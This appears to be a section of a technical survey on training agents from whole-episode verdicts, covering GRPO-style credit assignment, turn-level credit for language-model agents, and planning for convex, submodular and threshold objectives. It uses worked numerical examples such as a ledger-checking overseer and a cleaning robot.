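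Planning was again the obstacle, because the best policy may depend on the history. Elahi and colleagues therefore restricted the search to policies that depend only on the current square and trained them with REINFORCE. Such a policy can't remember which coins it has collected. If a coin lay at the end of a corridor, the agent would have to walk in and back out through the same squares. It could do this only by choosing its direction at random, and it would sometimes turn back too early. Elahi and colleagues mention giving the policy a memory, but warn that this is often intractable for long episodes.

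### Comparing whole episodes

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) uses almost the same model for an overseer who compares two episodes instead of judging one. The chance that the overseer prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is μ(s(τ₁) − s(τ₂)), where s is a weighted sum of known trajectory features. As with single verdicts, the features don't have to be sums over steps, so the best policy may depend on the history.

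The agent keeps a set of policies that could still be the best given the comparisons so far. In each round, it runs the two policies whose average features differ most in directions it is unsure about. If it knows the transition probabilities, the main term of its regret after T rounds is of the order of κd√T. Otherwise, the regret has further terms that depend on the episode length and the numbers of states and actions.

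This regret measures lost latent score rather than lost passes, so the agent in the earlier example would be indifferent between playing safe and gambling. Pacchiano and colleagues show that their regret is equivalent to one based on preferences between policies, but they define those preferences by the policies' average scores. Comparisons between individual episodes can favor a different policy. Suppose one policy always scores 0, and another scores 10 in a fifth of its episodes and −1 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 1.2, but the overseer would prefer its episode only about 42% of the time.

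### Who supplies the features

All these guarantees assume that someone has listed the features that matter to the overseer. This is a serious objection, because designers often ask for verdicts when nobody can say what makes an episode good. If the overseer fails sessions with deletions but no feature records them, two sessions that differ only in a deletion get the same predicted chance of passing, so the agent has no reason to avoid deletions. The margin shrinks with more data whether or not the features are right, so the agent can become confident in a wrong estimate.

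A designer could avoid omissions by giving every possible trajectory its own feature. The logistic model could then match any pass probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. But the agent would be learning a table with one entry per trajectory, and a verdict on one trajectory would give it no information about any other.

The guarantee depends on which features are chosen, even among features that express the same rule. Here are three descriptions of the economical overseer, all with pass probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. In the second and third, s₁ and s₂ are +1 for a check and −1 for a skip.

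| Features | Number of features | Smallest B that allows the true weights | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, c₁, c₂ and c₁c₂, all halved | 4 | 20 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 1, s₁, s₂ and s₁s₂, all halved | 4 | 4 | 57 |
| s₁s₂ alone | 1 | 2 | 9.5 |

The last description has by far the best guarantee, but whoever chose it already knew that the overseer cares whether the two actions match.

Someone must similarly supply a reward machine's labelling function. With the logistic model, the designer must choose the features but doesn't have to state the full rule, because the agent learns how much each feature counts and in which direction. A designer who suspects that some of 20 yes-or-no facts about a session matter can include all 20 as features.

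Including interactions between facts could require many more episodes. With a constant, those 20 facts make 21 features, and adding every product of two facts brings the total to 211. If κ stays the same, the overseer's part of the bound for single verdicts grows about 3,200-fold, so reaching the same average shortfall could take ten million times as many episodes. Much of that increase may come from the proof. The main term for comparisons grows in proportion to d, which would mean about 100 times as many episodes.

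## Training on the undivided verdict with policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which Chatterji and colleagues used in their grid experiment, make the actions in passing episodes more likely and those in failing episodes less likely, without estimating how the overseer judges. Supporters see no need to divide the verdict among the steps, because the calculation works for any score of a whole episode.

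### The gradient of a pass rate

Let θ be the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and let xₜ be what the agent sees before it takes action aₜ. This could be the current screen or, for a language model, the whole text so far. The probability of a trajectory is the product

p_θ(τ) = p(s₁) · π_θ(a₁|x₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π_θ(a₂|x₂) · …

and the pass rate J(θ) is the sum of p_θ(τ) y(τ) over all trajectories. The gradient of p_θ is p_θ times the gradient of its logarithm, so

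∇J = Σ y(τ) ∇p_θ(τ) = E[y ∇log p_θ(τ)].

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's probabilities don't contain θ, so they drop out of the gradient and leave Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|xₜ). The probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1 whatever θ is, so this expression averages zero. We can therefore subtract a constant b, called a baseline, from the verdict without changing the result:

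∇J = E[(y − b) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|xₜ)].

A baseline near the pass rate makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the policy gradient formula for an ordinary return, but no step of the derivation requires the return to be a sum. The formula's sum over steps comes from the policy's probabilities, and the verdict multiplies that sum. The formula therefore holds for any holistic verdict. The verdict can also be noisy, as long as the overseer's standards don't change with the policy parameters θ.

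The economical overseer passes the ledger session only if the agent checks exactly one payment. Suppose the agent checks the first payment with probability p and, independently, the second with probability q. The gradient with respect to p weights each passing episode by 1/p if the agent checked the first payment and by −1/(1−p) if it skipped it. "Check, skip" occurs with probability p(1−q), so it contributes 1−q. "Skip, check" occurs with probability (1−p)q, so it contributes −q. The other two episodes fail and contribute nothing. The total is 1−2q, which is also the derivative of the pass rate p(1−q) + (1−p)q with respect to p. An agent that starts at p = 0.6 and q = 0.4 will therefore learn to check the first payment and skip the second.

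The formula gives only the local slope, though. If p and q are both 1/2, both slopes are zero even though half the episodes fail. An agent that remembers its first action doesn't get stuck there, because checking more often after a skip raises its pass rate. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) extend the policy-gradient theorem to tasks whose observations and rewards depend on the whole history, and train the agent's memory together with its choice of actions.

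One familiar shortcut needs step rewards. If the score is a sum of rewards, those before step t are already settled when the agent chooses aₜ. Their products with ∇log π_θ(aₜ|xₜ) average to zero, so the learner can credit aₜ with later rewards alone. *History-Gradient Aided Batch Size Adaptation for Variance Reduced Algorithms* (2019) explains that the estimate is unbiased with or without the shortcut. A single verdict at the end leaves no earlier rewards to drop. The learner can still use a different baseline at each step, because the formula holds for any baseline that depends only on what happened before the action. A common choice is the expected verdict at that point, as estimated by a second network called a critic.

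### Eight attempts at one task

Critics for large language models take a lot of memory and compute, so many developers compare several attempts at the same task instead. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. With a pass scored as 1 and a fail as 0, the mean verdict is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. GRPO divides these numbers by the group's standard deviation, √(2×6)/8 = 0.433, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. Every step of an attempt receives the same number, so if a passing attempt has 40 steps, all 40 get +1.73, including any mistakes the model later corrected.

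Subtracting the mean doesn't change the objective. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that subtracting the mean of all the attempts is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to using the average of the other attempts as the baseline. In the example, when the current attempt passes, the other seven average 1/7. The difference between 1 and 1/7 is 6/7, and multiplying it by 7/8 gives 0.75, the same result as subtracting the mean of all eight.

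Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. With large groups, GRPO maximizes the average over tasks of 2 arcsin √p, where p is a task's pass rate, instead of the average of p. An extra percentage point counts about 2.3 times as much on a task with a 5% pass rate as on one with a 50% pass rate. The best policy for any single task stays the same, but the division matters when one network has to make tradeoffs between tasks. Some variants leave out the division. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that leaving it out gives less weight to questions with only a few correct answers, which may be valuable to learn from.

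If all the attempts in a group pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With a pass rate of 5%, this happens in 66% of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick give a figure of 44% for Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems.

### What uniform credit costs

Giving every step the same credit adds noise. Suppose each of the eight attempts includes a useless search with probability 1/2. Both passing attempts include it with probability 1/4, and the update then makes the search more likely unless all six failing attempts include it too. Neither passing attempt includes it with the same probability, and the update then usually makes the search less likely. These errors cancel out on average, but longer episodes have more of them in each update.

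In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) call a turn routine if no action the agent might take there would affect the distribution of outcomes. All other turns are critical, and the decision density ρ is the fraction of turns that are critical. Adding routine turns leaves the average update about the same size, but the variance of the update grows in proportion to their number. With a perfect critic, turn-level credit removes this noise, and its advantage in signal-to-noise ratio grows as 1/√ρ. Errors in the critic bring some of the noise back.

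One experiment compared turn-level credit with uniform credit in an artificial game where the agent has to choose the correct doors, with routine turns in between. When one turn in 51 was critical, turn-level credit had a signal-to-noise ratio 17.4 times as high as uniform credit, but uniform credit needed only about 2.1 times as many training steps to reach the same performance. When every turn was critical, the two methods needed about the same number of steps. The step counts exclude the extra runs that supplied the critic's estimates.

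The policy was a small network, and Pernot and Retault had no measurements of ρ for real language-model agents. Their analysis suggests that how much uniform credit hurts training depends on the overseer's rule as well as the length of the episode. Under a veto, every turn where the agent might commit a violation is critical until it commits one. Uniform credit may therefore hurt less under a veto than in an equally long task where a single choice decides the verdict.

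### Are episode verdicts enough for long tasks?

Agents' episodes now usually last from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on assigning credit in language-model training. In one software-repair setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode.

Some developers still train on one score per episode, including scores that are not sums of per-step rewards. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent whose entire reward becomes zero if it makes more than one tool call in any round. The training method compares the final rewards of whole attempts, so this rule needs no special treatment.

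In *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, MiniMax (2026) calls outcome rewards "insufficient" for trajectories of up to 192,000 tokens with thousands of actions. The company therefore adds two rewards to the one for task performance. A process reward penalizes badly formatted tool calls and language mixing, and favours well-structured reasoning. A speed reward compares the completion time with a reference time. Each action's credit is the sum of the rewards from that step on, minus a baseline. The description of these rewards doesn't include a test of how much each one helps.

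Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that outcome rewards appear insufficient because developers make too few attempts at each task. If the pass rate is p and attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts include both a pass and a fail is

1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ.

A model that passes a task 5% of the time has a 34% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts and an 81% chance in 32. Pu and colleagues therefore use large groups and keep the hardest tasks in training. They also use each batch of attempts for only one update and penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point.

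One test of this method used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates everyday applications and unit tests check the result. The model got credit only if it passed every test. After training, a 14-billion-parameter model completed 86.9% of the standard test tasks and 67.6% of a harder set, and topped the public leaderboard in February 2026. A similar approach raised another model's score on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified by 16.6 percentage points. These results are strong evidence that outcome-only training can work on long tasks. But going from eight attempts to 32 takes four times as many verdicts, which is much easier when unit tests provide them than when a person has to watch every episode.

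*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares episode-level and turn-level credit more directly, also on AppWorld. Its method runs the task's acceptance checks after every turn. If Φₜ is the fraction of checks that pass after turn t, the turn earns 0.5(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), and a successful episode earns 1 more. For each turn, the trainer sums two advantages, one from comparing the total scores of whole attempts and one from the rewards still to come. As a control, the paper also tests GRPO with the same total scores but uniform credit. The table shows the percentage of standard test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

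| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with outcome only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| GRPO with final progress added | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Progress credited to each turn | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |

Adding progress to the total made no consistent difference, so the gain seems to come from the timing of the credit. Turn-level credit beat outcome-only training most clearly in the smallest model. In the largest model, another outcome-only method reached 78.5%, practically the same as turn-level credit.

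Pu and colleagues' 86.9% is higher than any of these scores, but they used a different base model and allowed longer interactions at test time. Testing whether turn-level credit still helps when groups are large would require comparing the methods with the same model and number of attempts.

Turn-level credit can also do harm. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that GiGPO compares turns that start from identical observations in different attempts. If only two attempts reach a certain screen and one passes, the action taken there in the passing attempt gets the credit, even if a later turn decided the outcome. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies this over-rewarding of rare, lucky actions as a major source of instability. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by giving turn-level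 credit less weight when most of the variation in outcomes comes from what happened afterwards.

### What the added rewards assume

Some of these additions only make the updates less noisy, while others give the agent a different goal.

| Addition | What it assumes about the verdict | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline based on what happened before the turn | Nothing | Variance only |
| Credit for progress on acceptance checks | Finishing part of a task has some value | The ranking of policies that sometimes fail |
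| Process rewards | Good format and structure have value of their own | The objective |
| Speed reward | A fast pass is better than a slow one | The objective |
| Discounting of later rewards | A short pass is better than a long one | The objective |
| Ending the episode after a badly formatted call | One such call deserves a fail | The objective, unless the overseer already fails these episodes |

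*Agent World Model* (2026) uses early termination, with a reward of −1 for the badly formatted call.

Discounting can have a large effect in long episodes. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, the first action's return is 0.38 if the episode passes after 20 turns and 0.14 if it passes after 40. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, GiGPO used this discount and completed 57.0% of the standard tasks with the largest model, well below GRPO, although it received the same progress rewards as their own method. They attribute the low score to the discount, because they found that discounting shortened episodes and made the agent fail more of the hard tasks.

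Ma and colleagues prove that their progress rewards leave the optimal policies unchanged when the task is solvable, but the rewards can change which of two imperfect policies scores higher. Suppose a pass is worth 1.5. A policy that passes 60% of episodes and makes no progress in the rest averages 0.9. A policy that passes only 50% but completes 90% of the checks when it fails, earning 0.45 for each failure, averages 0.975. In potential-based shaping, the 1999 method that theirs resembles, a final correction cancels the progress rewards so that the total equals the verdict. Ma and colleagues omit this correction so that failed attempts with different amounts of progress have different totals.

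Their measure of progress also includes only checks that fail at the start. A rule such as "leave the other alarms alone" is satisfied before the agent does anything, so it is excluded. If the agent breaks the rule, the episode fails, but the turn that broke it loses no progress reward.

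## Optimising convex, submodular and threshold objectives of a whole episode

A policy gradient follows the local slope of the pass rate, so it can stop at a poor policy, as it does for the exactly-one rule when the agent checks each payment half the time. If the designer can write the score of an episode as a formula, a planner can search for the best policy directly. Supporters of this approach see no reason to replace a known formula with step rewards that only approximate it. The search is practical for some formulas, where the agent needs to remember only one extra number, but for others no efficient algorithm can get close to the best score in every case.

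### Average behaviour and single episodes

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a building with two wings. Each evening it flips a coin to choose a wing and spends the whole night there. Over many nights it divides its time equally between them, but every morning one wing is dirty.

The occupancy of an episode, written d_τ, is the fraction of its steps that the agent spends in each state. Averaging over the episodes of a policy π gives the average occupancy d_π. A common measure of how evenly the agent spreads its time is the entropy

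F(d) = −Σ d(s) ln d(s),

which for two wings is 0 if the robot stays in one and ln 2 = 0.693 if it divides its time equally. The robot's average occupancy is (½, ½), with an entropy of 0.693. Its entropy on any single night is 0, so the average entropy per night is also 0. A robot that changes wings halfway through every night scores 0.693 on both measures.

The average-occupancy objective, F(d_π), applies F to the occupancy averaged over episodes, while the single-trial objective, E[F(d_τ)], applies F to each episode's occupancy and then averages the scores. An overseer who judges episodes one at a time uses the single-trial objective. The two are equal when F is a weighted sum of occupancies, as it is for ordinary step rewards, so the distinction rarely comes up in standard reinforcement learning. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues,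 2022) points out that researchers have also treated the two as equal for other objectives, which can lead to the wrong policy. The paper gives the example of a trading strategy that its owner can run only once.

The economical overseer's rule has the same problem. If c is the fraction of the two payments that the agent checks, the verdict is 4c(1−c), which is 1 for exactly one check and 0 otherwise. The agent that tosses a coin for each payment fails half its episodes, but its average c is ½, and applying the formula to that average gives a perfect score of 1.

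### Convex objectives as a series of reward problems

Convex reinforcement learning covers objectives that are concave functions of occupancy, which the agent maximizes, and convex functions, which it minimizes. F is concave if the score of a mixture is at least the mixture of the scores:

F(λd + (1−λ)d′) ≥ λF(d) + (1−λ)F(d′), for any λ between 0 and 1.

Entropy is concave. Convex examples include the highest of several costs and the distance between the agent's occupancy and an expert's, which is useful for imitation.

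These problems are fairly easy for average occupancy. If an agent can achieve two average occupancies, it can achieve any mixture of them by choosing between the two policies at random before each episode. Small changes in occupancy also change F almost linearly, so its slope can serve as an ordinary reward. For entropy, the slope is

r(s) = −ln d_π(s) − 1,

which gives a higher reward to states the agent rarely visits.

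Mutti and colleagues credit Hazan and others with introducing this kind of problem in 2019 and solving it with the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeats four steps:

1. Compute the average occupancy of the current mixture of policies.
2. Set each state's reward to the slope of F at that occupancy.
3. Find the best policy for those rewards by ordinary planning.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with some weight.

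Suppose the robot always spends eight hours of a ten-hour night in the left wing. The slope gives a reward of −0.78 per hour on the left and 0.61 on the right, so the planner returns the policy "always stay on the right". Giving the new policy a weight of ⅜ makes the average occupancy (½, ½).

Zahavy and others described the problem in 2021 as a game between two players. One chooses a policy, and the other chooses the rewards under which that policy's average behaviour scores worst. Each player's turn is a standard problem. For example, when F is the highest of several costs, the second player picks the cost on which the current policy does worst.

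The same steps can make single episodes worse. Before the update, the robot's entropy was 0.500 every night. Afterwards, it spent three nights in eight entirely on the right, with an entropy of 0. The entropy of its average occupancy rose from 0.500 to 0.693, but its average entropy per night fell from 0.500 to 0.313.

Randomizing within the night helps. If the robot tosses a coin every hour to choose a wing, its average entropy per night is 0.640, because it divides most nights roughly evenly between the wings. If the night lasted only two hours, the average would be 0.347, since the robot would spend both hours in the same wing on half the nights. Changing wings halfway through gives 0.693 for either length of night.

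Mutti and colleagues bound how much an agent can lose by optimising average occupancy when an overseer will judge n episodes by their combined occupancy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

4LH √(2S ln(4H/δ)/n),

where S is the number of states, H is the episode length and L limits how fast F can change. The bound shrinks as n grows, so the distinction hardly matters to someone who judges thousands of episodes together. It says nothing useful about one episode. With two states, ten steps, L = 1 and 95% confidence, it is 207 for n = 1, although two scores could then differ by at most 2.

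The evidence that the loss can be large comes from their three deliberately small examples. In one, an agent had to divide six steps equally among three states. The best single-trial policy did so every time, while the best policy for average occupancy chose at random in all three states and sometimes produced uneven episodes. In another, the agent had to match an expert who spent a third of the time in one state and two thirds in the other. Over 12 steps, the single-trial policy always matched the expert exactly, while the average-occupancy policy sometimes did not. These examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is in larger tasks.

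### Planning for one episode

*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) proves that the best single-trial policy may need memory. In its example, an agent starts in one of two rooms at random, returns to a hub after each visit and has to balance its time between the rooms. From the hub it should go to the room it didn't start in, but the hub looks the same in either case, so the agent has to remember where it started.

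Adding the whole history to the state would solve this. Santos and colleagues instead add a running occupancy, which records how much time the agent has spent on each state and action so far. The reward is zero until the end, when it equals F of the final occupancy. The running occupancy is easier to update than a full history, but it leaves just as many states, because they discount later steps by a factor of 0.9 and two different histories then never have the same running occupancy.

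If every step counts equally, the order of the visits doesn't matter, and the agent can just count its visits to each state. Six steps among three states give 729 possible sequences but only 28 sets of counts. With 100 screens and 20 steps, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences and about 2.5 × 10²² sets of counts, which is still far too many to list.

A better summary can't solve every case, because the problem is NP-hard. Santos and colleagues show this by a reduction from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers n₁, …, n_N add up to a target k:

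1. The agent passes through N states in a fixed order.
2. At state i, it chooses whether to include nᵢ.
3. Its cost at the end is (sum of the included numbers − k)².

The cost is a smooth, convex function of occupancy, and the environment is deterministic. The agent can achieve zero cost exactly when the answer to the subset-sum instance is yes, so a fast planner for every problem of this kind would also solve subset-sum quickly.

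The same problem is easy when the cost is computed from average occupancy, because the agent can include a number half the time. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 5 and the target is 4. Including each with probability ½ gives an average sum of 4, so the cost is zero. But the sum in any single episode is 0, 3, 5 or 8, and the average cost of those sums is 8.5. Always including just the 3 gives a cost of 1.

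Planning seems to be a bigger obstacle than learning for convex objectives of single episodes. Mutti and colleagues adapt Chatterji and colleagues' optimistic algorithm to these objectives and show that its regret grows only as √N over N episodes. But they assume that F is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent has a planner that solves each problem exactly.

Santos and colleagues respond to the hardness result by planning only for the agent's current situation. Before each action, Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible continuations from the current state and running occupancy, gradually focusing on actions that did well in earlier simulations. The agent takes the action that looks best, observes what happens and searches again. The search finds the best action if the number of simulations grows without limit, but hard cases may require an impractical number.

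The experiments used 4,000 simulations per action on three standard tasks, with ten runs for each setting. One objective was to visit all states and actions as evenly as possible, and the other was to imitate a good policy. The table shows the average cost per episode, so lower is better.

| Objective and task | Random actions | Best policy for average occupancy | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even visits, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
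| Even visits, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Even visits, MountainCar | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, MountainCar | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Tree search did better in every case except imitation in Taxi, where it tied. When the objective was even visits, the policy optimised for average occupancy was barely better than random actions, which suggests that optimising the wrong objective can lose most of the benefit. The episodes had 200 steps, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the first 22 steps carried 90% of the weight, so the experiments provide little evidence about long episodes. The method also needs a simulator of the environment.

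### Diminishing returns

Suppose a drone photographs fields. From position X it sees fields 1, 2 and 3, from Y it sees fields 3 and 4, and from Z it sees fields 2 and 3. The score is the number of different fields it photographs. Y and Z each add two to the score if visited first, but after X, Y adds only one and Z adds none.

A score F on sets of visited states is submodular if adding a state v to a smaller set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger one:

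F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B), whenever A is contained in B and v is not in B.

An objective is monotone if an extra visit never lowers the score. The lenient overseer's rule is both submodular and monotone, because the first check adds 1 to the score and a second adds nothing. The exactly-one rule is submodular but not monotone, because the second check lowers the score. The both-payments rule is not submodular, because the second check adds more after the first has been made.

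Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) prove in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score on every problem with a monotone submodular score. If the best score is OPT, such an algorithm can't even guarantee OPT/(log OPT)^(1−γ), for any positive γ, so the fraction it can guarantee must shrink as OPT grows.

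Planning a day of errands gives some idea of why. Each errand can be done at several shops, and the agent must find a walk of limited length that completes as many errands as possible. A shop's value depends on which errands the rest of the walk completes, and the distance it adds depends on which shops are nearby. *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (Anand, Banerjee and Ali, 2025) uses a problem of this form to prove the same limit. Finding the route is hard even in a completely predictable environment, where the agent needs to remember only its location and the step number.

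Prajapat and colleagues' practical method, submodular policy optimization (SUBPO), is a policy gradient that credits each step with its marginal gain,

gⱼ = F(states visited up to step j) − F(states visited before step j).

The gains add up to the final score minus any score for the starting state. The method weights each action by the sum of the gains that come after it, minus a baseline. If the drone visits X, Y and Z in that order, the gains are 3, 1 and 0, so the three moves get credits of 4, 1 and 0 before the baseline is subtracted. This is the same as giving every action the final score of 4 and adding the score the drone had already earned to the baseline, so the method works for any set function and leaves the objective unchanged. But the method requires scoring unfinished episodes, which is easy with a formula and much harder with an overseer who only says "pass" or "fail" at the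 end.

SUBPO has two constant-factor guarantees, both under strong assumptions. One applies when each state has an action that takes the agent there from anywhere, with the same high probability of success. If the policy depends only on the step number, a version of SUBPO with Frank–Wolfe updates gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score. Any policy that the gradient method can converge to gets at least half of the best score. Under these assumptions the agent doesn't have to plan a route, because it can try to reach any state in one move.

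The other guarantee applies in any environment but limits how far returns can diminish. The curvature c is the largest fraction of a state's standalone value that earlier visits can remove. SUBPO gets at least a fraction 1 − c of the best score any policy can achieve, including policies that use the whole history. If every state keeps at least 40% of its value, SUBPO is guaranteed at least 40% of the best score. In the drone example, Z loses all its value after X, so c = 1 and the guarantee is zero. The same is true of the lenient overseer's second check.

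In one experiment by Prajapat and colleagues, an agent collected bananas, apples, strawberries and watermelons on a grid. Each type of fruit had a quota, and items beyond the quota earned nothing. The agent's chosen action succeeded 90% of the time, and otherwise a random action replaced it. They ran each method 20 times on each of ten generated grids. SUBPO with a memory of the whole episode did best, and a version without memory did slightly worse. They compared both with a standard policy gradient that gave each location its standalone value on every visit. In several of their tasks, this baseline got stuck collecting the same reward repeatedly.

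Memory mattered more in a building with two rooms joined by a corridor. The version without memory explored mainly one room, while the version with memory also learned to explore the other. A memoryless policy could have solved this task, because its state included the step number, but the method didn't find one.

In a driving task with 13 turns and up to 700 steps, the score was the area the car's camera had covered. The car trained by SUBPO learned to drive around the track. The car trained on standalone values stayed near the start, where its camera earned the same reward at every step. This additive reward clearly failed, but the result doesn't show that additive rewards fail in general, and Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that other rewards can train the car by standard methods.

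Anand and colleagues try to make SUBPO more efficient by discarding redundant states from each episode before computing the gradient. A state v is redundant next to u if v adds little once the agent has visited u, and u would be hard to replace. For the drone, Z is redundant next to X because Z adds nothing after X and only X shows field 1. With their settings, each round of pruning removes about 65% of the states under consideration. They report higher rewards than earlier methods. However, the program has to compare every pair of states in an episode to find the redundant ones, so it isn't clear that pruning saves computation in long episodes.

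### A planner that uses visit probabilities

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Submodular Objective Functions*, use a method closer to Frank–Wolfe. They replace the score with its multilinear extension F̂(x), where x lists the probability that the agent visits each state-action pair at some point in an episode. F̂(x) is the expected score if each pair were visited independently with its probability in x.

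Their planner starts with all probabilities at zero. In each round, it estimates how much each pair would add to the score on average, treats those amounts as ordinary rewards, and finds the best policy for them. It then moves the probabilities a small step towards that policy's. The result achieves at least 63% of the highest possible value of F̂, apart from small errors in the practical version.

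The guarantee is for the extension, which can differ greatly from the real score because visits in an episode are not independent. Suppose an agent picks one of ten corridors at random and stays there for all ten steps, so it sees one corridor per episode. If its visits were independent, it would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of seeing any given corridor, so the extension gives a score of 6.5. In general, F̂ can exceed the real score by a factor of up to H. F̂ depends only on the average frequency of each visit, so variety between episodes raises it as much as variety within them.

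The planner reduces to ordinary planning when the score is a plain sum. When the agent can choose freely from a list of items, the planner recovers the classical algorithm for that problem, given a suitable rounding method. It also outperformed the baselines in a navigation task based on scans of real buildings. However, the analysis uses a very conservative step size, which would require about 900 million rounds of planning for ledger sessions with 100 screens, 20 steps and five actions.

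### Reaching a target total

A threshold objective is the probability that an episode's total reaches a target G. The running total x is the only extra memory the agent needs. Let V_t(s,x) be the best chance of success from state s with total x at step t. After the last step,

V_{H+1}(s,x) = 1 if x ≥ G, and 0 otherwise.

Before that,

V_t(s,x) = maxₐ Σ p(s′|s,a) V_{t+1}(s′, x + r(s,a)),

where the sum is over the possible next states s′. A planner computes these values backwards from the last step. Santos and colleagues' recursion has the same form, with the running occupancy in place of the single number x. If the reward is random, the sum also runs over its possible values.

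Suppose the agent has two steps left. At each step it can take 1 point for certain or gamble, with a 40% chance of 3 points and a 60% chance of nothing. The table assumes the agent makes the best choice at the last step.

| Points still needed | Chance of success if it takes the certain point now | Chance of success if it gambles now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
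| 5 | 0 | 0.16 |

For example, an agent that needs 3 points has a 40% chance of getting them on its first gamble. If it loses, it can gamble again, which adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to its chance of success. An agent that maximized its average total would always gamble, so it would fail 36% of the time when it needed 2 points.

If the rewards are non-negative whole numbers, the planner needs only G + 1 values for the total, because everything at or above the target counts the same. For the 20-step ledger sessions with 100 screens and a target of 30 points, there are 62,000 combinations of screen, total and step number. For some rewards, the number of totals can still grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the reward available doubles at each of 20 steps, starting from 1, there are more than a million possible totals.

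Rounding rewards reduces the number of running totals the planner must track. If it rounds every reward up to a multiple of 0.05, the rounding adds less than one point over 20 steps, and a target of 30 needs about 600 values. The resulting policy reaches 29 points at least as often as the best policy reaches 30. It might still miss 30 often, and a threshold objective gives no credit for coming close.

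### The largest or smallest reward

Some overseers judge an episode by its best or worst moment. For example, a diver may keep only the day's highest score, and a passenger may rate a drive by its most frightening second. For these objectives, the agent needs to remember the largest or smallest reward so far. This remembered reward has at most as many possible values as there are different rewards, however long the episode is. The lenient overseer's rule is a maximum if a check earns 1 and a skip earns 0, and the both-payments rule is a minimum of the same rewards. A veto is also a minimum, which is another way to write the all-success objective.

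An agent can do without this memory in a predictable environment, where the value of an action is the larger of its immediate reward and the expected value of what follows. This calculation doesn't work in a random environment. Suppose the agent has just earned 5, and its last reward will be 0 or 8 with equal probability. The expected last reward is 4, so the calculation gives 5. But the largest reward will be 5 half the time and 8 half the time, which averages 6.5.

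### Exact and approximate planning

Exact dynamic programming needs a summary of the episode that the agent can update after every step and that determines the final score. The full history always qualifies, so the important question is whether a smaller summary does too.

| Objective | What the agent must remember | Number of values | Exact planning is practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave function of average occupancy | Nothing | 1 | Usually, to any chosen accuracy |
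| Largest or smallest reward | The largest or smallest so far | At most the number of different rewards | Yes |
| Total reaches a target | The running total | G + 1 for whole-number rewards | If there are few possible totals |
| Entropy of one episode | The number of visits to each state | Grows quickly with the number of states | If there are few states |
| Coverage of m regions | Which regions it has seen | 2^m | If there are few regions |

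With 20 regions, there are about a million sets to remember, which a computer can handle. With 100, there are about 10³⁰.

When the summary is too large, the possible approximations depend on what makes the problem hard. Subset-sum is NP-hard, but a planner that tracks the running sum can solve it easily if the numbers are small. For 100 numbers of up to 1,000 each, it needs a table of about ten million entries. The hard cases have numbers with many digits, and the planner can round them if coming close to the target is good enough.

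Rounding doesn't help with coverage. In the errands problem, every gain is already 0 or 1, and the difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of errands. Two walks that have each completed ten errands may need different continuations, so a planner can't treat them as the same state just because their scores are equal.

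## Treating episode-failing violations as a constraint on probability

To maximize the chance of an episode without violations, a planner needs to remember only whether a violation has already occurred. But an agent with no other goal could get a perfect score by doing nothing, since an agent that never opens the ledger can't delete anything from it. The designer also wants the payments entered, so the agent has to do useful work while avoiding violations.

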